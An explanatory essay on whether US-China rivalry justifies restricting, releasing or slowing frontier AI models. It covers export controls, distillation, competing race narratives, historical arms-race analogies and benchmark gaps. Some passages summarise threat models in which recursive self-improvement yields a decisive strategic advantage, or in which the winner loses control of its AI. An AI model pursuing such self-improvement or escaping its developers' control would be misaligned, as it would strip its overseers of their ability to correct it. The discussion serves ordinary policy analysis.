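# Geopolitical Rivalry as a Reason for Caution or Openness with Frontier AI Models

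## The argument from rivalry, step by step

*2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026), a policy paper published in May 2026 by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, considers in one sentence what would have followed if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. It says the Chinese Communist Party would have had the earliest access to a system that finds software vulnerabilities and links them into attacks without human help, and could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, in April 2026, after it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept the model from the public because attackers could have used the same skill. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Project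 Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got the model first so they could find and repair the flaws.

The sentence about the Chinese laboratory is a short example of the argument from rivalry, which holds that a developer should act in some way because a more dangerous rival will otherwise gain a capability or the lead. A lead is the time between one side reaching a capability and the other side reaching it. In the United States, the rival is almost always China. The argument is older than Mythos Preview. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic urged that democratic societies lead in AI and that authoritarian countries not use it to gain military dominance. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treated Mythos Preview as proof that AI models had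 become tools of national strategy.

### Models, chips and developers

An AI model of this kind consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training on huge amounts of text and other data. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In the United States the best known are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models, Moonshot AI with Kimi, Zhipu with GLM, MiniMax, and ByteDance, which created TikTok.

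Who controls a model after training depends on what the developer does with its weights. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's service and never receive the weights, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut off access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, including by removing its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. American developers mostly keep their strongest models closed. Chinese developers have often published theirs, though Anthropic sees signs that they now hold back the best ones. In a restricted release, such as that of Mythos Preview, the developer keeps the model closed and gives access only to a small group of selected users.

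Training a model and running it for users both take enormous computing power, or compute. American companies such as Nvidia design the best specialised chips for this work, and firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan help to make them. Because so few countries are involved, export controls can work. These controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain destinations, and the United States applies them to advanced chips, and the machines for making them, when the buyer is Chinese. The controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their leading models on controlled chips in South-East Asian data centres. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,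 Thailand or Brazil, according to the news report *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026). The Commerce Secretary keeps wide discretion over which buyers will need further safeguards (Wang, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, 2026), so the rule may be strict or lenient in practice.

Distillation can partly make up for a shortage of chips. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them, which passes on some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but American developers allege that Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of models they have no permission to use.

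### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument from rivalry needs five premises:

1. Someone will build the capability whatever one careful developer does.
2. A rival is close to building it.
3. The rival would be more dangerous with it.
4. Getting there first reduces that danger.
5. The proposed step protects the lead at an acceptable cost.

People who make this argument seldom state all five premises, and premise 1 is the one they most often treat as obvious. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either forgoes its benefits or leaves it in the hands of authoritarian powers. This claim concerns what one developer would achieve by abstaining. It leaves open whether governments could stop or slow the capability, and anyone who uses the argument to defend export controls assumes that they can, to some extent.

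Premises 2 and 4 are in tension, because a closer rival makes it seem more urgent to act but leaves the leader less time to benefit from arriving first. If Chinese developers are a few months behind, whoever reaches a capability first has a few months to use it. If they are three years behind, the leader has plenty of time, but could also have taken more care in developing it. To illustrate the value of a lead, Amodei's June essay compares a nation with powerful AI facing one that has none, or one that is three years behind, to an army of Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. Anthropic's own estimate in May put the American lead at "at least several months", so the gap would have to widen before the comparison applied.

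The comparison in Premise 3 mixes two kinds of danger. A government might deliberately use the capability to do harm, and a laboratory with weaker safeguards might let harm happen, for instance by publishing weights that a criminal then uses. A country could have a dangerous government and careful laboratories, or the reverse.

In *The Race to What?*, the commentator Stefan Bauschard (2026) questions premise 4. He asks on which capabilities a country must lead, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in models turns into military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also asks why, if AI does become strong enough to outweigh all of those, we should assume that the United States will still control it. Bauschard does not show that a lead is worthless, and he thinks democracies should keep enough capability to deter aggression. But his questions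 show that premise 4 usually lacks a mechanism. The sentence about Mythos Preview comes closer than most to supplying one, since it names the capability, the likely user and the target.

Only premise 5 depends on which measure is proposed. A reader could accept the first four premises and still reject a given measure because its drawbacks are too great or because it would not protect the lead.

### Four conclusions from the same premises

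Rivalry can be used to argue for building AI faster. On 13 September 2026, a reporter in Ireland asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also reported his view that winning would itself help with the risks. His argument rests almost entirely on premise 4 and barely addresses the downsides considered in premise 5. He allowed for some guardrails but attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces".

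One step in the argument is to restrict access. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it reasoned that capabilities like the model's would soon spread to people with no commitment to using them safely, so defenders needed a head start. It also called the model's abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead". Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate on the company's behalf that it also refuses its models to users in China and, since September 2025, to companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are headquartered there.

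Rivalry can be a reason to release models openly. *US aims to dominate AI but China's open-source approach is unstoppable* (2026), an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post, contrasts the two countries' strategies in its headline. If a country fears depending on another's closed models, published weights give it a supply that no foreign government can cut off, and each business that builds on them is one its rival has not captured. An American can make the same argument for releasing US models openly. Some evidence suggests that openness wins users. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. However, OpenRouter's customers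 shop around, and Anthropic maintains that large companies have been slower to adopt the Chinese models than the closed American ones.

One step in the argument is that no one should slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Yet he wants companies and governments to agree on a slower pace, and Anthropic has taken some first steps by itself. Bauschard has doubts about the lead, but he grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

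Trump spoke in Ireland one day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Both men believe China must not get ahead, but they disagree about premise 5. Amodei thinks the United States could keep its lead during a coordinated slowdown, while Trump presented checks on development as giving up that lead.

### Anthropic's case for a lead

*2028* is the fullest statement of the argument by a frontier developer. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could free authoritarian governments from their reliance on people to carry out surveillance and repression. The company also expects AI to shape the military balance, with new capabilities reaching the field in weeks. It expects AI to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials as well, so that a lead in one technology widens into a lead in several. Finally, Anthropic warns that if the two countries are nearly level, companies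 on both sides will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. This last danger comes from the closeness of the contest, so it would exist even if the rival were benign.

Anthropic's central factual claim in the paper is that Chinese laboratories have talent, energy and data but too little compute. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, according to which Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing performance in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic argues that better algorithms do not make up for this, because finding them takes experiments that require compute. As models do more of the research on their successors, the side with more chips should pull further ahead.

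Anthropic argues that Chinese models are so close to American ones because their makers gain access to controlled chips, through smuggling or data centres abroad, and distil American models. On smuggling, it cites a case in which US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

The two scenarios differ in whether Washington shuts those doors. In the first, it shuts them, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American laboratory makes a jump comparable to Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set rules and strengthen their defences. In the second, Washington leaves the doors open, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Beijing compensates by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. Anthropic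 therefore asks for tighter controls with more money for enforcement, measures against distillation, and active promotion of American AI exports. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but expects them to go best while the United States holds a large lead.

Anthropic cautions in the paper that calling the competition a "race" can give the false impression of a finish line beyond which one side has won for good. It prefers to describe a continuing contest on four fronts: how capable a country's models are, how well its own economy and government adopt them, how widely the rest of the world uses them, and whether the country stays politically stable through the upheaval. A country could trail in model capability and still gain the advantage through adoption at home and abroad. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Anthropic itself describes a "race for compute" and a "neck-and-neck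 race".

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures, since it sells closed models and the measures would hold back competitors who undercut it. That is a reason to check its claims, many of which rest on outside reports that a reader can consult. The choice of scenarios is a more serious weakness. Anthropic describes one in which tight controls produce a long American lead and another in which loose controls produce parity, but none in which Washington tightens controls and Chinese developers keep up anyway. The Lawfare article suggests that something like this has already happened, since the gap narrowed during three years of growing restrictions, and that trying to preserve the lead through denial may have sped up its loss. Anthropic replies that executives at Chinese laboratories themselves name the shortage of chips as a chief constraint. Both can be true, because controls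 may have left Chinese developers weaker than they would otherwise be without giving the United States the lasting lead that premise 5 requires.

### The same argument in Beijing

People in any country can make this argument. In June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, told a conference in Beijing that Mythos was a "cyber nuclear weapon" and that China could not leave it solely in the hands of others. Shen (2026) reported his reasoning in *Mutually assured disruption?*. Zhou said the Americans had been astute to form the Glasswing alliance, but it shut China out, so American organisations could scan Chinese systems for weaknesses with a tool that Chinese defenders were not allowed to see. He argued that a Chinese equivalent would restore deterrence like that between nuclear powers.

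All five premises appear here with the countries' roles reversed, and so does the remedy. At the same conference, 360 presented its own tool for finding vulnerabilities and, openly imitating Glasswing, offered it first to Chinese technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Zhou Hongyi claimed that it already matched Mythos. The evidence for this is thin. Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026), a piece of company publicity, reports 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which regulators had confirmed 105.

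Others in China see even higher stakes. In *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, the reporter Laura Zhou (2026) describes an academic who thinks China must not lose the race, and that failing to overhaul its innovation system could weaken even its leverage over Taiwan.

Anthropic would answer that the two cases differ because a democracy would use such a model with more restraint than the Chinese Communist Party. That is premise 3, the only part of the American argument that the Chinese version cannot simply copy. Zhou Hongyi has less need of it, because deterrence requires only that the United States is an adversary and has the weapon. He asks for parity, while Anthropic asks for a lead of one to two years. These aims are incompatible, and progress by either side gives the other a new reason to hurry.

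## Whether the United States and China are in a race

The claim that the United States and China are in an AI race can mean three things. It can mean that many developers are moving fast. It can mean that the two countries are heading for a finish line, and that the first to cross it will gain a permanent advantage. Or it can mean that they are lasting rivals, each wanting to be ahead at any given moment. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, so each needs its own evidence.

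| Claim | What would have to be true | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast development | Many developers build AI as quickly as they can | Spending, hiring, short intervals between new models |
| Finish-line race | Reaching some capability first brings a permanent advantage | A mechanism that makes the lead permanent, and governments organising themselves to get there first |
| Lasting rivalry | Relative position always matters, and a side that falls behind can recover | Export controls, subsidies and military programmes that respond to the other side |

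AI development is clearly fast, but Katja Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that companies and countries can build AI at top speed without speed being their best move, even on purely selfish grounds. She compares this to chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, which is a bad strategy for winning anything. Her title comes from a second image, in which rival cities drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city cannot learn what is inside its own horse by watching its neighbours haul theirs in.

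Grace thinks the distinction between hurrying and having an incentive to hurry matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on agreements, since the other side will supposedly never stop. Both justifications require the incentives to favour speed, and people can hurry even when they don't. Her argument doesn't show that speed is a mistake, though, because a government with good reason to expect large gains from hurrying would be right to hurry.

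### Decisive strategic advantage

The idea of a finish line owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a superiority in technology and other areas sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The capabilities people usually have in mind are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work at least as well as humans, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

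Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct how believers expect such a system to lead to domination. In the believers' account, AI takes over AI research and each generation of systems builds a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Progress no longer has to wait for human researchers, and a small lead grows until competitors cannot close it. The leader then uses its systems to develop new weapons, perhaps missile defences that cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent, or cyberattacks that stop it from retaliating. Finally, the leader forces every other AI programme to shut down, by threat or by attack. This account assumes that the leader can control its own AI systems.

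A growing lead can mean a widening gap in capability or in time. Suppose one country follows exactly the same path as another, six months behind. If capability on some measure doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Faster progress makes the six-month lead more valuable, but the follower still reaches any given level six months later. To make the lead permanent, the leader must either do something irreversible in those six months or have an advantage, such as more chips, that lets it improve faster from the same starting point.

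The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a country could "win" a military AI race in a lasting sense only by conquering its competitor, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They say that if policymakers have that in mind, they should tell the public. The professors also doubt that AI self-improvement would keep accelerating, because technologies normally bring diminishing returns and hardware and electricity would still be scarce.

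In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that most technologies have no finish line. Electricity, cars and computers made a few inventors rich but hardly changed the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI would create a threshold like that only if it improved itself very rapidly, and in that case he expects the winner to lose control of the system because there would be no time to correct it. By this argument, people cannot consistently dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and also insist that safety must wait because winning is vital.

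This is a little too simple, since some leads last a long time without anyone dominating the world. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades. An AI leader might also lock in customers and technical standards. Arbel and Tokson see few signs of this because users switch between models easily, and it would in any case be a normal commercial success. A finish line of some sort could therefore exist without decisive strategic advantage, but the argument that a country should accept a serious risk of catastrophe to cross it first depends on that advantage.

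Mateusz, in a post on the forum LessWrong written at the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to run together:

1. AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It would be good for the United States to be the one that gets it.
3. The United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Trying is still its best option once rivals have reacted.

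He doubts the third claim most. He argues that being much stronger is not enough, as the United States found in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and that its advantage over China is far smaller than it was in those wars. If the third claim is false and both countries race anyway, they could end up heavily armed with no winner, much like in the Cold War nuclear standoff.

The technology writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, has a related doubt. Chinese laboratories are behind, but not by years. Unless superintelligence gives the first country to build it an immediate, decisive advantage, Wang expects them to build it soon after the Americans, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb.

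There could still be a finish line. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung strongly oppose racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), but they think the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible in how much AI engineering AI coding agents do. A paper from the policy institute RAND, summarised by Jack Clark in *Import AI 473*, starts from the same uncertainty. It recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, because no one knows the best strategy.

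### The claim that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, objects to the finish-line story on different grounds. He grants that AI might at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but argues that China is not seeking such an advantage. In a book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

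Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces the story of the race to 2017, when the Chinese government alarmed American defence circles by publishing a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition, among other things, would leave America behind its Chinese competitors.

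The stronger version, with AGI as the finish line, spread among officials in the Biden administration after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* spread it further in 2024. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, soon afterwards started an investment fund based on the same thesis. Later that year a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's report cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI for a decisive advantage.

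That history is a good reason to check the claim, but it can't refute it. People with something to sell may be right about a threat, and China's 2017 plan was real. China's actions since then are better evidence.

### What Chinese plans and spending show

The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to get AI used across industry, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 has one cautious phrase about exploring paths to general AI. China's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread gradually through an economy and were not won by any country. The government also has not moved to pool the country's computing power, which it would almost have to do for a state-led AGI project.

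Funding figures support the same conclusion. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, written for The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke add that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers think current methods are a step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies.

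Some Chinese companies want to join the race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Senior officials also speak freely of rivalry. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software.

Low spending is also weaker evidence about China's aims than it appears, because a country that cannot buy enough chips will spend less on AGI whether it wants AGI or not. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says China emphasizes adoption partly because it suits a country with strong industry, plenty of data and limited compute. The official plans were also written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and within two months of the announcement Zhou Hongyi was calling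 for a Chinese equivalent.

Rendall and colleagues look for outward signs of a finish-line race on both sides and find few. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that surrounded nuclear weapons, and in public China neither talks nor acts as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The United States hasn't consistently acted as though it were in such a race either, and at one point allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A secret programme could escape this kind of test, but one on the necessary scale would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. On the public evidence up to December 2026, China's government wants AI leadership and wide use of AI, and some Chinese companies want AGI, but there is no sign of a national project to reach it first.

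### Rivalry without a finish line

A race between countries can be dangerous even if nobody can win it for good. In *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. In a definite race, such as a marathon, only the final order counts, and nobody can reverse it. An indefinite race has no end, positions can always change, and being behind is dangerous for as long as it lasts. Their example of an indefinite race is the naval contest between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Neither country could build a battleship that settled the contest permanently, but each feared being weaker for a time because of what the other might do.

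Prasad and Welch apply this to AI in two ways. A country that uses AI to grow faster will have more industry to draw on in a long war, and industrial output did much to decide the Second World War. And if China's leaders believed they had caught up with the United States but would soon fall behind again, they might attack Taiwan while they could. Prasad and Welch conclude that the United States should try to extend its lead, unless fears about AI safety become overwhelming.

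This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that a race without a finish line isn't a problem, but it supports less than it is meant to. A growing lead could provoke the attack it was meant to deter, because a rival might strike before it falls further behind. Relative position is also hard to judge, since a government can stay ahead for years on the wrong measure. An editor's note in the article points out that navies before 1914 built too few submarines and that the value of aircraft carriers in the next war came as a shock.

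Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but they take a different view of how it behaves, because knowledge about AI leaks. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that a model could improve its answers by reasoning for longer. Competitors then knew which approach to pursue, and DeepSeek published a model of the same type four months later. If that is typical, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rival. Rivals take much longer to match advantages in chipmaking, which depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

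The two governments behave like rivals. Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that Chinese companies had been getting as much as a quarter of their computing power from chips abroad, access that Washington moved to close off in November. China had responded to earlier controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and creating a $47.5 billion fund for its semiconductor industry, according to Werner (2024) in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. International relations scholars call this pattern a security dilemma: each side takes steps to protect itself, the other sees them as threats and responds, and both end up less secure. Werner fears that talk of permanent AI dominance has the same effect, because a Chinese leader who believed it would have to catch up or stop the Americans.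 Her examples mostly show China responding to chip controls, so they are weaker evidence that rhetoric alone would have provoked a response.

### How politicians use the race

American politicians most often bring up the race when arguing against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, said America would beat China by out-innovating it and should not burden developers with "European style regulations". Vice President JD Vance warned that if the United States paused for safety, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went furthest when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly and told them to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend.

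These statements assume different kinds of race. Vance's warning makes sense only if falling behind would be close to permanent. Cruz describes ordinary competition in innovation, where a country can catch up and voters would normally weigh a safety rule's drawbacks against its benefits. Hegseth compares two risks without saying how large either is.

The idea of a race has supporters in both parties. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has said that a country behind on AI would be behind everywhere. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* that keeping the lead had bipartisan support at a congressional hearing in June. In July, Representative Brian Babin (2026) argued in *Trump sees the China threat* that winning required smart policy, not government control. Companies have used the same appeal. A website funded by the investment firm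 Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a 2024 bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this pattern the Regulation Sacrifice. A country gives up safety rules now to move faster and plans to restore order once it has won. He argues that this works only if the lead will last, if the rules would have slowed developers significantly, and if being first adds more safety than giving up the rules takes away. Citing competition with China does not by itself show that any of these conditions holds.

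Abiri finds a narrower version in Beijing. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others. The same month, the government's final rules for generative AI dropped a draft requirement that developers obtain a licence in advance, but kept political censorship and security assessments. Abiri links that relaxation to competition with the United States, though this half of his case is much less well documented than the American half. He concedes that the evidence is circumstantial, because Chinese officials deliberate in private.

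At international meetings, the two governments' positions reinforce each other. American officials reject strict global limits, arguing that authoritarian rivals would ignore them, and Chinese officials oppose any framework that might contain China's progress. Race rhetoric in one country can also weaken people in the other who want more caution. The White House opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring a race for "global dominance". When the plan came out, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said it made life very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails.

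In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI. Three days later Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* (2026), the Chinese commentator Mei Yang took the order as a sign that the United States was turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. A change of vocabulary is poor evidence of a crash programme, but Americans interpret Chinese plans in much the same way.

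### Two races that outlived their evidence

Allied scientists in the Second World War had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. But the German army concluded early in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, as the historian Mark Walker recounts in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). German research continued on a small scale while the American project grew into a vast industry.

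In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a colleague of Heisenberg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. Some of his superiors wanted more proof, and they got it in the spring of 1945, when the mission captured Heisenberg's unfinished reactor and most of the leading German scientists.

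Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the bomb project because he believed only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. Once he learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one, he asked to leave and was gone by Christmas. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled why his colleagues stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few worried about their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarking months before Rotblat left that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The first test took place in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

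The race was a sound reason to start the project, given what the scientists knew in 1939. By the time that reason disappeared, the project had other purposes, and almost nobody reconsidered it because of the news from Strasbourg. AI development already has other purposes too. American developers compete with one another for customers and investors, and they would keep competing even if China stopped developing AI.

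The comparison is poor in other respects. The German programme had stalled, whereas Chinese developers keep releasing capable models that anyone can examine. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Americans are mistaken about the aims of a very active competitor. The Allies were also fighting a world war, in which a German bomb even a few months ahead of theirs could have been catastrophic. Sam Roggeveen observes in the Lowy Institute article that it is less clear that coming second mattered so much in the Cold War.

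The "missile gap" dates from that later period. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights, but he could not publish them. Christopher Preble shows in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) that the issue also appealed to people in places where defence cuts had eliminated jobs.

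Satellite photographs showed that the United States was well ahead. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for long-range missiles, and the true number was about four. But Kennedy's administration had already sped up its own missile programmes, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Many historians think that Nikita Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because the Soviet Union was weak in long-range ones. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, acknowledged in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

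The belief in a missile gap survived because the contrary evidence was secret and because the belief was useful to candidates, the armed forces and manufacturers. The missiles stayed in the budget even after the estimate was corrected. The parallel with AI is closest where politicians infer Chinese intentions from a few speeches and then treat the inference as settled.

The comparison with the Cold War missile gap is limited because satellites can count launchers, whereas AI capabilities, as Rendall and colleagues note, are hard to count and tests of them are often imprecise. A single set of photographs is therefore unlikely to settle the argument about AI. The Soviet threat was also real. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States, and historians still disagree about how far the American build-up of the early 1960s was responsible for this.

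## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The argument from rivalry holds only if the rival is close behind. Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to seven months behind the best American ones. Others range from about six weeks to eight months, because analysts use different tests and calculate the gap differently.

### Counting the months

An analyst measures the lead by finding the earliest American model that did at least as well as a new Chinese model on the same tests, then counting the months between their release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular score that combines several tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Claude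 Fable 5 had scored 60. The 3.4-month gap measures how recently American models reached GLM-5.2's level, but not how long Zhipu would need to reach 60.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) measures the lag in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how much earlier American models reached a Chinese model's score, and the forward-looking gap is how long after a leading American model's announcement a Chinese model will match it. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, the backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months, a range because K3 scored between two American models with different release dates. The forward-looking gap was much longer, since scaling01 expected from the trend in Chinese scores that a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. When the leader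 has just made a big jump, the backward-looking gap can stay small even though the follower needs much longer to catch up.

Those figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability by finding the values that best predict all the known scores. A model therefore gets more credit for doing well on hard tests, and models can be compared even if they took different tests. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. scaling01 trusts that figure less because K3 is especially good at coding, and 58 percent of the index's weight goes to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, which carry out jobs in many steps with little supervision.

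Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on its index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap always between four and 14 months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared open-weight with closed models from January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on the index. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points would normally take about seven months. The lag in points can differ from the lag in months because progress comes in jumps, and a strong American release immediately adds points to the gap but no months.

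News reports often give the gap as a percentage rather than a length of time. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence said it fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 percent, also describing this as a record low. These numbers do not form a series, and none can be converted into time without knowing how fast scores on the test are rising.

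### The British tests of hacking skill

Since Mythos Preview, the most closely watched comparison has been in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first measurement of the gap in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with closed ones, but the open-weight models it covers, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese, and the closed models they matched are American.

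AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were suitable for someone technical with little security experience, and the eight hardest would normally take an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

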